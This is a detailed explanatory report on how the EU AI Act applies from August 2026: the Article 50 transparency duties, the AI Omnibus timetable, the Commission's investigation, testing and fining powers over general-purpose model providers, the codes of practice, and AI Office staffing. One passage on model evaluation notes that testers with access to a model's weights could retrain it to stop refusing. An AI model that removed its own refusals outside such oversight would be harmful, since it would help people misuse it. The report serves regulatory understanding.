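# The EU AI Act from August 2026: enforcement against general-purpose AI providers and the Article 50 transparency rules

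## What the AI Act requires and what changed on 2 August 2026

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to investigate and fine companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The transparency duties of Article 50 also began to apply that day. They require organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and label deepfakes and some AI-written text.

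The Act ranks AI systems by risk, and the European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet to build face-recognition databases. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, which carry the heaviest duties. The third, which Article 50 addresses, covers systems that may mislead people into believing, for example, that a chatbot is a person or that a fabricated video is a recording. Most AI in use falls into the lowest level and is subject to few or no obligations under the Act. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, outside this ranking, because a model that can write essays, contracts and code has no single use to rank.

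### Models, systems, providers and deployers

Who owes which duty depends on two distinctions. The first is between a model and a system, and Article 50 applies only to systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, but the public rarely uses one directly. An AI system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or an image generator, which a company makes by adding an interface, instructions and filters to a model.

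The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Someone who generates a birthday video for their family is neither, because the Act excludes purely personal, non-professional use from the definition of deployer.

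These roles depend on what a company does with a particular model or system, so one company can hold several at once. For example, a firm in Lyon might train its own general-purpose model, sell subscriptions to a chatbot built on it, and advertise the chatbot with videos the chatbot generated.

As the model's provider, the firm must keep technical documentation, pass information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and the firm must also assess and reduce that risk.

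The chatbot is an AI system, and its provider must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The provider must also put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video the chatbot generates.

If the marketing department then publishes a clip in which a well-known chef appears to praise the product, the firm also becomes a deployer and must tell viewers that AI generated the clip. The mark already in the file does not satisfy this duty, because viewers cannot see it. The Commission uses a similar case in its Transparency Guidelines, its non-binding interpretation of Article 50. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the final text uses an image-generating chatbot whose output may also count as a deepfake to show that the duties are cumulative.

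Other businesses hold fewer roles than the Lyon firm. A bakery chain that uses the chatbot to illustrate its adverts is only a deployer. A software company that rents access to the model and sells a legal assistant under its own name is the provider of an AI system, while the Lyon firm remains the provider of the underlying model. A video platform that only hosts the chef clip is not a deployer. On Reed Smith's reading of the Guidelines, hosting services and broadcasters are not deployers as long as they only pass on other people's content and have no authority over the use of the AI, even if they display a label. The Commission still strongly encourages them to help with labelling.

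A Californian company that sells a chatbot in Europe has the same Article 50 duties as a European one. Under the final Guidelines, however, Article 50 should not apply to a provider outside the EU merely because others use its system in Europe in an incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised way. Releasing a complete AI system as open source does not exempt it from Article 50, but open-source components that are not themselves systems, such as models or datasets, are exempt.

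### The timetable and the AI Omnibus

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application, including for most of the high-risk rules. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed those high-risk rules when it took effect on 27 July, six days before they were due. Its formal title is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the position Parliament adopted on 16 June, which matches the final law. The Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The law was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July, and the legislators had it take effect on the third day after publication as a matter of urgency.

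| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; the transparency duties of Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; the ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material |
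| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and exam scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices |

The original Act sets the first date and gives providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus sets the December dates and the 2028 date.

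Parliament and the Council explained in the law's preamble why they postponed the high-risk requirements. The technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the requirements were late, and so were the common specifications and guidance that might have replaced them. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the rules depend on. The legislators concluded that keeping the old date would have added compliance costs that outweighed the benefit of keeping it. The new dates are fixed and will apply even if the standards are late again. In the preamble, the legislators ask the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time, but there is no penalty if it doesn't.

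One of these reasons also applies to Article 50, since the same national authorities enforce much of it. The legislators still kept its date and granted a narrower extension. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 got four extra months to start marking their output, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. The extension covers only marking. If the Lyon firm launched its chatbot in 2025, it had to tell users they were interacting with AI and label its deepfakes from 2 August 2026, but it did not have to mark its output until 2 December. If it launched on 3 August 2026, all three duties applied immediately.

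Reed Smith reports that, under the final Guidelines, there is no duty to go back and label older content. The cut-off is based on the date of generation for deepfake images, audio and video, and on the date of publication for text on matters of public interest. An article that a chatbot wrote in July and a website published in August can therefore need a label.

The December ban was not in the 2024 Act. Parliament and the Council added it in response to AI-generated child abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude ones. For adults, it covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system exists to produce such material, or if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result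 and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to produce such material. An advertising agency that makes lawful pictures with an image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards therefore does not break the ban, even if the generator's provider does.

### Who polices what

The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* lists three enforcers of Article 50. By default, national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in each member state, enforce it. The AI Office, part of the Commission, does so for the systems it supervises. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, does so when an EU body is the provider or deployer. Separately, the Commission alone has authority over general-purpose models.

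Most large chatbots come from the company that trained the underlying model. Before the Omnibus, it was less clear how the AI Office and national authorities divided responsibility for these products. The amended Article 75 settles this by giving the AI Office exclusive competence to supervise and enforce "the obligations under this Regulation" for an AI system when the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. Those obligations include Article 50, so if such a chatbot fails to tell users that it is an AI, or produces unmarked images, the AI Office can bring a case against its provider but a national authority cannot.

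The Omnibus also extended this rule to companies within the same undertaking, roughly a corporate group. Without this change, if one subsidiary trained a model and another sold the chatbot built on it, national authorities would have supervised the chatbot. The AI Office also has exclusive competence over chatbots that are part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, even if the model comes from an unrelated company.

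The AI Office has exclusive competence when the same provider develops both the model and the system, except for AI in products under Annex I, safety components of critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. None of these exceptions covers an ordinary chatbot. A national authority would keep a case about a talking toy, even if the toymaker had trained the model itself, because toys fall under Annex I.

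The AI Office's competence over deployers is narrower, covering only those that are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. The Lyon firm therefore answers to the Commission in all three of its roles, including for the chef clip. The bakery chain answers to its national authority for any deepfake in its adverts, although the same chatbot made them. One authority can therefore oversee what a product's maker built while another oversees what its customers publish. The software company also answers to its national authority for its legal assistant, because it did not develop the underlying model.

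A national authority that has good reason to suspect a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the Office a reasoned request for action. The Office must reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. As Article 75 is worded, an authority that gets a refusal cannot then take the case itself. Having a single enforcer means that a chatbot provider deals with one office instead of 27 countries' authorities, but everyone else depends on that office having the time and the will to act.

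The AI Office has considerable powers over AI systems on paper. The European Parliament and Council gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority and set them out in more detail. It can ask for information informally, or demand it by a decision that carries fines for incomplete or misleading answers. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, and it can order a company to give it access to an AI system. During a case, the company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of finding against the company. Before finding against a company, the AI Office must show it the preliminary conclusions. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company complies. The AI Office must publish its decisions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase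 the fines.

### Fines

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes. Article 99 of the Act sets this limit. For large companies the higher figure applies, so the limit is 3% once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million.

Under Article 99, the maximum fine for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two figures, not the higher. These firms have fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million can therefore be fined at most €300,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and up to €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million,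 the maximum fine for an Article 50 breach fell from €15 million to €3.6 million.

The extension applies to Article 50 and most other duties, but not to the banned practices, for which fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. A small mid-cap that sells a nudification app from December 2026 can therefore be fined up to the higher of those figures, while the limit for a small firm is still the lower one.

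All of these are maximums. National authorities apply them under their own countries' penalty rules, which must take into account the economic viability of smaller firms and may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. The AI Office applies the same maximums for the systems it supervises.

### The weight of the Act, the Guidelines and the Transparency Code

Companies preparing for Article 50 work with three texts. The Act is the only binding one, and it applies directly in every member state. The Transparency Guidelines set out how the Commission interprets Article 50, though the Court of Justice could interpret it differently. Although the Guidelines are not binding, Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use them as their primary reference. The third text, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Transparency Code), is voluntary.

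The Commission published the Guidelines on 20 July 2026, before formally adopting them. Its press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), did not indicate that any step remained. However, the Commission's covering document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), shows that it had approved only the content of a draft. Formal adoption was to follow once all the language versions were ready, and the Guidelines would apply "only from that moment". Translation takes longer than the two weeks that remained before the Article 50 duties began to apply.

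The Commission reportedly adopted the Guidelines formally on 5 November 2026, under the document number C(2026) 7702. Adoption on that day is very likely, but the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), gives neither an adoption date nor a document number. The page says the Commission "adopted" the Guidelines, but that word could be left over from July. The translations are better evidence, because the Commission had been waiting for them. The page now offers the text in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages (all but Romanian) and was last updated on 5 November.

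If that date is right, the duties applied for about three months before the Guidelines formally did. The gap probably mattered little, because the duties came from the Act, the Commission's interpretation had been public since July, and companies were already treating it as final. The missing translation would hardly have excused a provider that failed in September to tell users they were interacting with an AI.

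The Transparency Code was finalised sooner. Independent experts drafted it with input from hundreds of interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as a set of practical steps for meeting the coming duties. One part covers how providers can mark content and make it detectable, and the other covers how deployers can label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Code does not cover the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot, so companies choose their own measures for that, taking the Guidelines into account.

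The Commission concluded on 8 July that the Code is adequate, and the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, did the same on 9 July. According to Reed Smith, the Commission has said that its enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code, and authorities may count adherence in a company's favour when they set a fine. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods are equally adequate, and may have to answer more questions.

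An authority can still investigate a signatory that follows the Code and find it in breach, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the Omnibus that codes under the Act have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. A company that follows an official harmonised standard does get that presumption, which means authorities start by assuming that it complies. The General-Purpose AI Code, the separate 2025 code for model providers, has the same limited legal effect.

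The Transparency Code helps a company predict an authority's questions and gives it a credible answer to them. The European Commission told companies in July that the Code "provides legal certainty", which overstates its effect by the legislators' own account. The legislators even cited the Code's modest status as a reason to abolish the Commission's power to formally approve such codes through an implementing act, a type of binding secondary rule. If the Commission judges the Code inadequate, it can still write common rules on marking and labelling that bind everyone, including companies that haven't signed the Code.

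## The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose AI models

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office could hold talks with providers and receive their documents during the first year, but could not enforce those duties. It has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The law firm Orrick (2024) describes the Commission's jurisdiction over models as exclusive. Under Article 88, a national authority that needs help with its own case can ask the Commission to use its powers.

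### The duties and the models they cover

Article 53 puts four duties on providers. They must write technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. They must also publish a summary of the training content, the only one of these documents that the Act makes public. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

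Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the risk that a highly capable model causes serious harm across the EU, for example by making large cyberattacks easier. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

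A model falls under Article 55 if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values the model adjusts during training) and the number of tokens (words or word fragments) it learns from. If the Lyon firm trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it is 1.2 × 10^25, and the firm must notify the Commission within two weeks. The firm can still argue that the model does not carry systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its tested capabilities, its number of users and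 its access to tools.

If the Lyon firm released one model in May 2025 and its successor that October, the AI Office can already act on the successor. The firm has until August 2027 to make the older model comply, because it was on the market before 2 August 2025. WSGR advises companies to work out which of their models get the extra time and to record their reasoning. The extra time matters less for the most capable models, because leading developers replace them so often.

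### How a case begins

The AI Office can look into a provider on its own initiative. Article 89 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) lets it monitor whether providers comply with the Act and follow approved codes of practice.

Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can also complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) went online on 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began. If the software company that sells a legal assistant asks the Lyon firm for information on the model's limits and gets nothing, it can send the Commission a form in any official EU language. The form must explain why the software company counts as a downstream provider, which rule it thinks the Lyon firm has broken and what happened. Complainants must identify themselves, which may put off a small company that depends on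 the provider, even though the Commission treats complaints as confidential. People with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

Most other people have no formal way to complain about a model. The Commission runs a general complaints tool, but it covers AI systems, and the Commission tells people not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A novelist who suspects that a provider has no real copyright policy can write to the AI Office, but doesn't get the standing of a downstream complainant. That standing is useful if a complaint leads to formal proceedings, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, requires the Commission to hear the complainant's views before dropping the proceedings.

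The other formal route is a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that the European Commission recruited to advise on the Act. Under Article 90, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground could expose a provider that had not disclosed its training compute. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. The panel's rules, in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), require a simple majority of its members, which is at least 31 votes in a panel of 60. The Commission may then use any of its powers after informing the AI Board, but it doesn't have to act on the alert.

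### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach first. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work and the request is proportionate.

A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission decides how long the deadline is. It may request additional information only if that information is necessary for assessing compliance. The AI Office could ask the Lyon firm how it tested a model for dangerous capabilities, but would struggle to justify a question about next year's subscription prices. The firm's lawyers may answer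 on its behalf, but the firm remains fully responsible if they get something wrong.

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending it a request for information, asking for access to a model, or requesting changes to one. The dialogue gives the provider a chance to explain itself or fix a problem early, but the provider can't insist on having one. WSGR reports that the AI Office, in a recent FAQ, called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool and said it may use its formal powers if they don't resolve its concerns. The AI Office soon used those powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

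### Testing a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly in two situations. It can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without first showing that the provider's answers were insufficient. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, but it does not need the Board's approval.

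The Commission can ask for access to a model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) or through other technical means, including the source code. Under the procedural regulation, access may extend to the model's weights (the values it learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can set minimum speeds to prevent a provider from granting access but making the tests too slow to finish. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity.

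The kind of access determines what the AI Office can find out. Through an ordinary API, a tester might see the model refuse to help with a cyberattack. With access to the weights, the tester could retrain the model to stop refusing and see how much help it would give to someone who had stolen or downloaded it. The Commission may only ask for access appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, so checking whether a provider has a copyright policy would be unlikely to justify requesting a copy of the weights. The Commission's request must also give reasons and a deadline.

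The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, either directly from the scientific panel or through an open call or public procurement procedure. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff with any AI provider, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. An absolute ban might leave very few candidates, because many people who can test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

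### Ordering changes or removing a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of measure from a provider, where necessary and appropriate. The first is compliance with Articles 53 and 54. The second is action to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. The third is restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine.

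The provision for the first kind of measure does not mention Article 55, which leaves a gap. If the Lyon firm has no copyright policy, the Commission can order it to adopt one. If the firm has failed to report a serious incident, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55, but the power to order compliance does not clearly apply. The Commission would have to evaluate the model before it could require the firm to reduce risks. The power to restrict or withdraw a model carries no such condition, so on a literal reading the harshest measure has fewer preconditions than a milder one. In practice, the requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate, and the EU's general principle of proportionality, should stop the Commission from withdrawing a model over a late report.

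A recall also cannot retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A company that has published the weights can take down only the official copy, whereas one that runs the model on its own servers can quickly switch it off for European customers.

A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding against them. The Lyon firm might commit to delaying a feature until outside testers have examined it. If it breaks that commitment, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

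Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how the company can challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is urgent.

The procedural regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order a provider to act if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The order can keep a model off the market altogether. It requires only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that it appears at first sight to have done so. This is potentially the fastest of the Commission's powers and the most open to challenge in court. Articles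 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and a provider could argue that this does not include creating a new power.

### Fines

Article 101 caps fines for model providers at the same level that large companies face under Article 50: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a provider with €20 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

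Article 101 does not give smaller companies the lower cap on fines that they have for breaches of Article 50. If the start-up whose Article 50 fine could not exceed €300,000 also trained the general-purpose model behind its product, it could in theory be fined €15 million for a breach of Article 53, one and a half times its turnover. A fine of that size would be hard to defend because Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, but the start-up would have to rely on the Commission and the courts to keep it lower.

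The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaches the Act's rules for model providers;
- ignores a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

The same cap applies to all of them, and the Commission does not have to prove a breach of Article 53 or 55 before fining a provider for obstruction. If the Lyon firm had perfect documentation and a safe model but refused to let the AI Office test the model, to protect its trade secrets, it could face the same maximum fine as a firm that had never assessed its risks. Without this rule, a provider that had breached its obligations might do better by refusing to cooperate than by handing over the evidence against it.

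When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. The Court of Justice has the same power over these fines as over those for AI systems. Article 101 also refers to periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them and does not say when they apply. By contrast, the AI Office's powers over AI systems include daily penalties with a set maximum. The Office may therefore find it easier to put steady pressure on a chatbot's provider than on the provider of the model inside it.

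### Procedure and time limits

The Commission consulted on a draft of the procedural rules from 12 March to 9 April 2026. The law firm CMS (2026) told clients to prepare early because the access powers were broad and the draft tightly structured the rights of defence. The final regulation appeared on 21 July and took effect on 10 August, so for just over a week the Commission had its powers without the procedure for using them. It sent no formal requests in that time.

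A fining case starts when the Commission opens proceedings, although it can request information, test a model and request measures before that. If it thinks a fine may be justified, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing. The response can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The provider can request an extension before the deadline, but the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. The rules do not provide for an oral hearing.

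After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. The provider gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the full documents, and they must not tell the provider what they learn. This protects competitors and business customers who gave evidence, but it makes the defence harder. If a rival's test results suggest that the Lyon firm's model is dangerous, the engineers who built the model may be unable to read those results in full, even though they are the most likely to spot a mistake. The outside experts have a week to ask for a version they can share.

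The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Any investigative step, including a request for information or even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The overall limit is ten years, extended only while a case is before the Court of Justice. If a breach ended on 1 March 2027 and the Commission sent a request about it on 1 February 2030, it would have until 1 February 2035 to impose a fine. Further steps could extend that deadline, but not beyond 1 March 2037. After a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and attempts to enforce payment restart that period. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a later draft with a similar approach, under which six kinds of investigative step would restart the period for imposing fines,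 again up to ten years.

It is less certain whether the Commission can fine a provider for a breach that began and ended between August 2025 and August 2026. The duties already applied then, but the Commission did not yet have the power to fine, so a provider could object that the penalty was retroactive. The objection would be much weaker for a continuing breach, such as a provider's ongoing failure to publish a training-data summary.

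### The General-Purpose AI Code

Articles 53 and 55 state what providers must achieve but leave much of the method open. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code to fill in the detail, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains the Code's three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out practical steps for a copyright policy. The safety and security chapter is for the small number of companies whose models carry systemic risk.

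The Code's safety chapter can be more specific than Article 55, which only tells a company to assess and reduce the risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 in that chapter requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. A company might give these to a board committee, the managers who run model development, a chief risk officer and an internal auditor. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

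Signing the Code makes supervision more predictable. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. It also said that if a company could not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, it would treat the company as acting in good faith and work with it. Signatories belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. They can withdraw at any time. As with the Transparency Code, signing does not shield a company from a fine, because the duties come from the Act. For the same reason, breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine, though the company would then need another way to show that it complies with the Act.

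About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, Kroet (2025) reported just before the duties took effect. The Commission's public list has 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but gives no reason for the lower number. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to TechInformed, accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". TechInformed also noted that no Chinese companies were on the early list. Meta did not sign any of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path.

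Meta still has to comply with the Act, and so does xAI on transparency and copyright. Companies in their position must tell the AI Office what measures they have taken and how these meet the legal requirements. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code. For Commitment 8, a non-signatory might show that it has no separate risk officer but that an independent committee reviews every release and can block it. The AI Office would then have to judge whether that is good enough. Because the AI Office knows less about how non-signatories work, it may also send them more requests for information and for access to their models.

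The Code is legally voluntary, but this gives companies a practical reason to sign. Even those that refuse end up measuring themselves against it. Christoph argues that the incentive will work only if the AI Office visibly treats signatories and non-signatories differently. If Meta, which refused to sign, faces no more paperwork than Google, which signed, other signatories will have less reason to stay in.

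### How strong the powers are in practice

Christoph ranks the Commission's legal powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. The maximum fines are lower than the 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act and the 4% under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but the Commission imposes them itself. GDPR enforcement depends on national authorities, and critics say some of them are under-resourced and inconsistent.

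Sceptics expect the Commission to move slowly. Christoph finds some support for and against this view in the closest precedent, the Digital Services Act. Its duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks the investigations alone persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously. The team that ran them was larger and more experienced than the AI Office's.

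Very little of the expected delay comes from the AI Act itself. The fixed waiting periods add up to weeks, the structured dialogues are optional, and in an emergency the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case. However, the AI Office must find the provider's information insufficient before it evaluates a model for compliance, and it must evaluate a model before the Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk. The pace therefore depends mainly on the AI Office's staff and on how willing the Commission is to confront mostly American companies. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

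Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them firmly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. A Commission official described its plan as "constructive dialogue" with providers. The two approaches are partly compatible, because a company has more reason to be frank in dialogue if it believes an order could follow.

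A more serious weakness is that the Commission depends on what providers declare. A provider counts its own training compute, assesses its own risks and is the first to decide whether a failure was a serious incident. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The three organisations argue that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and evaluation results itself. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed.

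A fine for misleading answers deters a company only if someone can discover that the answers were misleading. The power to test models helps with this. For a model with systemic risk, the AI Office can run its own tests even if the provider's documents look complete. If the model easily does something its provider reported it could not do, that would be strong evidence of a misleading answer. Testing is less useful for checking past events, and is unlikely to reveal how much compute went into training or whether the company kept quiet about an incident six months earlier. For those, the AI Office needs records it can check against each other, or a whistleblower.

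## The AI Office's staff and its ability to test models

The AI Office's power to test models is useful only if its staff can run the tests, or at least judge tests that others have run. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission. The office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, which hires its staff under EU civil service rules. In December 2025 slides for member states, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission said it saw no need to turn the office into a separate agency, noting that it already enforces competition law and other digital laws itself.

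### The units, the scientific adviser and the expert panel

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, but only two work mainly on enforcement. The AI Safety unit examines how the makers of the most advanced models handle risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a model. The Regulation and Compliance unit handles the legal work. A serious case would probably need both testers to establish what a model does and lawyers to show that the provider broke a rule. The other four units cover robotics, innovation policy, health and life sciences, and AI for the public good.

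A lead scientific adviser works alongside the units. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant the following autumn, when Transformer published *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

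The scientific panel gives the office outside expert advice and can alert it to dangerous models, but its members are not a standing team of testers. The European Commission (2025) appoints the panel's 60 members in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their employers. It sought applicants with up-to-date technical or scientific knowledge of AI and its effects on society. The panel first met only shortly before the enforcement powers began. Uuk reports that by November 2026 it had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, who met the AI Board and the Act's Advisory Forum that month to discuss how the three bodies could work together.

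### How many people work on enforcement

Published figures for the office's staff range from about 35 to 145, mostly because they count different groups. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the whole office had 145 staff, including 34 in the compliance unit and 38 in the safety unit. These two enforcement units therefore had 72 staff, about half the office, though Politis put their total at 71.

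The lower figures each seem to describe one unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave the evaluation unit 36 people. This must be the safety unit, and the count may be slightly older than the official's. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, which is close to the size of either unit but well below the two together.

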